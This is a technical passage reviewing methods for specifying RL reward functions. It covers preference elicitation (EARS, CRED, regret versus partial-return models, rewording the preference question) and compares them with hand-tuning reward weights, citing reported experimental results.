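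The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in the chosen features and that every answer is consistent with one set of weights. A wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. The method never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so later answers can't reveal the mistake. Mistakes also become more likely as the search goes on, because the two options get closer in value under the remaining weights. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown how much this would matter with real people.

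### Questions about imagined runs

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses invented runs in a method called EARS. These runs may be impossible to carry out, but they spare the designer from training agents or collecting examples of bad behaviour. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and write a small set of features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then makes up totals for each feature and presents two outcomes that differ in at most two features, which makes it easier to choose the better one.

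In one test, a language model answered the questions using a written description of the goals. For one of two insulin-dosing objectives, the reward learned by EARS had a TAC of 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. EARS usually did better on the other objectives too, but did worse on one of the traffic-control objectives.

Shi and Knox describe an earlier manuscript of this work as pairing a language model with a human annotator. In the published experiments, though, the answers came from either a known reward function or a language model. The tests with a known reward used 1,000 or 2,000 preferences, far more than most people would be willing to give. The researchers leave open whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that may not be physically possible.

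### Changing the scene to get a better answer

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the runs realistic but changes the environment. Its program keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, so a wrong answer only makes the true weights less likely. To create a question, it samples several plausible and very different sets of weights, plans the best route under each, and finds the two routes whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It repeats this in different environments, for example with grass in place of gravel, and asks the most informative question it finds. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* also searches for informative environments, but its designer has to write a new reward for each one.

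Twenty-five people answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. In the first, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to keep it away from electronics. In the second, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The comparison methods either chose between random runs in random environments or varied the best route under the current average weights. These are the medians:

| | CRED | Random runs | Varied best route |
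|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All the differences in correlation between CRED and the other methods were significant except the one with random runs in the table task. Six well-chosen questions can therefore recover a simple reward quite accurately. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should avoid, so the experiment tested how well the method recovers a known preference. It did not include a comparison with weights set by hand. Someone who already knows that the coffee must stay away from electronics could put a large penalty on that feature without answering any questions.

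### Whether people choose by total reward

All the methods so far assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the partial return, because a clip is usually part of a run. They argue that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip. Regret captures the difference. When the environment involves no chance, it is

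regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

where V* is the best return still available from a state. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces the negative of the return in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing the first clip rises to 98%.

In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it has lost no points yet, even though a person can see that it is about to crash.

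Knox and colleagues also prove that choices based on regret, if there are enough of them, always contain the information needed to recover the best policies. Choices based on partial return may not:

- **Tasks that can end early:** Adding 2 to every reward in the example, so that each step earns 1, leaves every predicted choice between clips of equal length the same but gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal.
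- **Gambles without errors:** A risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the safe action earns 0. A person who judges outcomes prefers a win to safety and safety to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Only at 11 is the gamble worth taking.
- **Clips of one step:** The discount factor has no effect on the choices, although it may change the best policy.

"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" (Knox et al., 2022) tests whether people's preferences between clips of behavior are better predicted by partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, or by regret, a measure of how far the behavior falls short of optimal. Workers recruited online learned the rewards in a delivery game and then compared clips from it. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned from those choices with the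 regret model led to better policies.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up the case in which people choose by regret and the program assumes partial return. Without chance or discounting, the negative of one step's regret is

r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so a program that learned it exactly would still have the correct optimal policy. But a program limited to Hungry Thirsty's four reward values can't learn it exactly, because those values can't reward a change of state. If people approve of clips in which a thirsty agent walks to the water, the program might learn to reward being hungry and not thirsty for its own sake, which is the mistake the experts made. Even a more flexible program may add a small positive constant to the reward for every step, which could be enough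 to make going in circles worthwhile.

People can also prefer behaviour with a lower total reward because the reward is incomplete. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the returns displayed above them. In some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. This is a reason to ask people, who would have rejected a reward like the one that made BIRD's humanoid hop backwards.

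### Training people and rewording the question

If people don't choose as the program assumes, researchers can change the program or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026 version), using the same kind of delivery game. All participants learned the same rewards. Some then saw each clip's partial return or regret, and some learned how to calculate it. Instead of answering the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", others judged either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

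| Change | Intended basis | People (changed, control) | Did choices move towards it? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
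| | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Changing a few words in the question altered people's answers even though the rewards were the same. In a version of the game with random tunnels, rewording had no significant effect in the intended direction, but one question significantly moved people towards a basis it wasn't meant to encourage. Preferences therefore depend on the interface as well as the person.

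Training people to use partial return in the same game made the learned rewards worse, although their choices more closely matched the assumption built into the program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing information described above. The judgements of "better" and "worse" come from comparing curves without a significance test, and most groups were small. Showing people the numbers is also impossible in practice, because it requires the reward that the program is meant to learn.

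When a designer sets reward weights by hand, no program has to infer what the designer meant. If the designer writes 0.5, the agent receives 0.5, though the designer may misjudge how that weight will affect the agent's behavior.

### What each route asks of the designer

Neither tuning a reward by hand nor learning it from preferences is always less work. For the lander, the expert made more choices than any hand-tuner made adjustments, but the program could reuse the choices. Kompatscher and colleagues used groups of clips to teach a simulated robot to do a double backflip in 34 minutes. Choosing is also physically easier than showing a robot what to do. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people in another study who guided a robot by hand.

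Some rewards are easy to set. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated people to press buttons in a reaction task. Without a penalty for effort, any success bonus from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect accuracy, and varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. Only the balance between distance and effort needed care. When such a wide range of values succeeds, a few guesses take less work than collecting preference comparisons.

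A linear reward is easy to inspect, whether its weights are hand-written or learned. In Gran Turismo 7, the weights learned for aggressive driving included almost no penalty for collisions, which a designer could see and reject before training an agent. A neural-network reward has no weights that can be read this way, so the designer has to infer what it rewards from the behaviour it produces or the scores it gives to test clips.

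Hand-set weights have the clearest advantage when someone needs to correct a known fault. Someone who notices that P25's agent stays at the water because of the 0.3 can change that number. With learned weights, they need clips that show the fault, enough new choices to outweigh the old ones, and some luck to keep the other weights from moving too far. A manual edit can go wrong too, as it did when the expert tuning the racing car raised one penalty too far, but that expert knew exactly what had changed and could change it back.

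Asking people to choose between behaviors is more useful when nobody can name the fault. For example, a person may see that a robot's walk looks wrong without knowing which reward term to change. The experiment with the elf suggests that people who hold a false belief about the environment will express it whether they compare behaviors or edit the reward directly.

The designer still has to choose features when linear weights are learned from preferences. If no feature measures how hard a care robot presses, no set of preferences can produce a penalty for pressing hard. Interactive Reward Tuning needed four hand-written terms to describe the splits. Kompatscher and colleagues taught the same movement to the same kind of robot with 616 preferences and no such terms, because a neural network learned from the robot's joint angles and positions. Even a network can learn only from what its inputs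 contain and what people can see in the clips.
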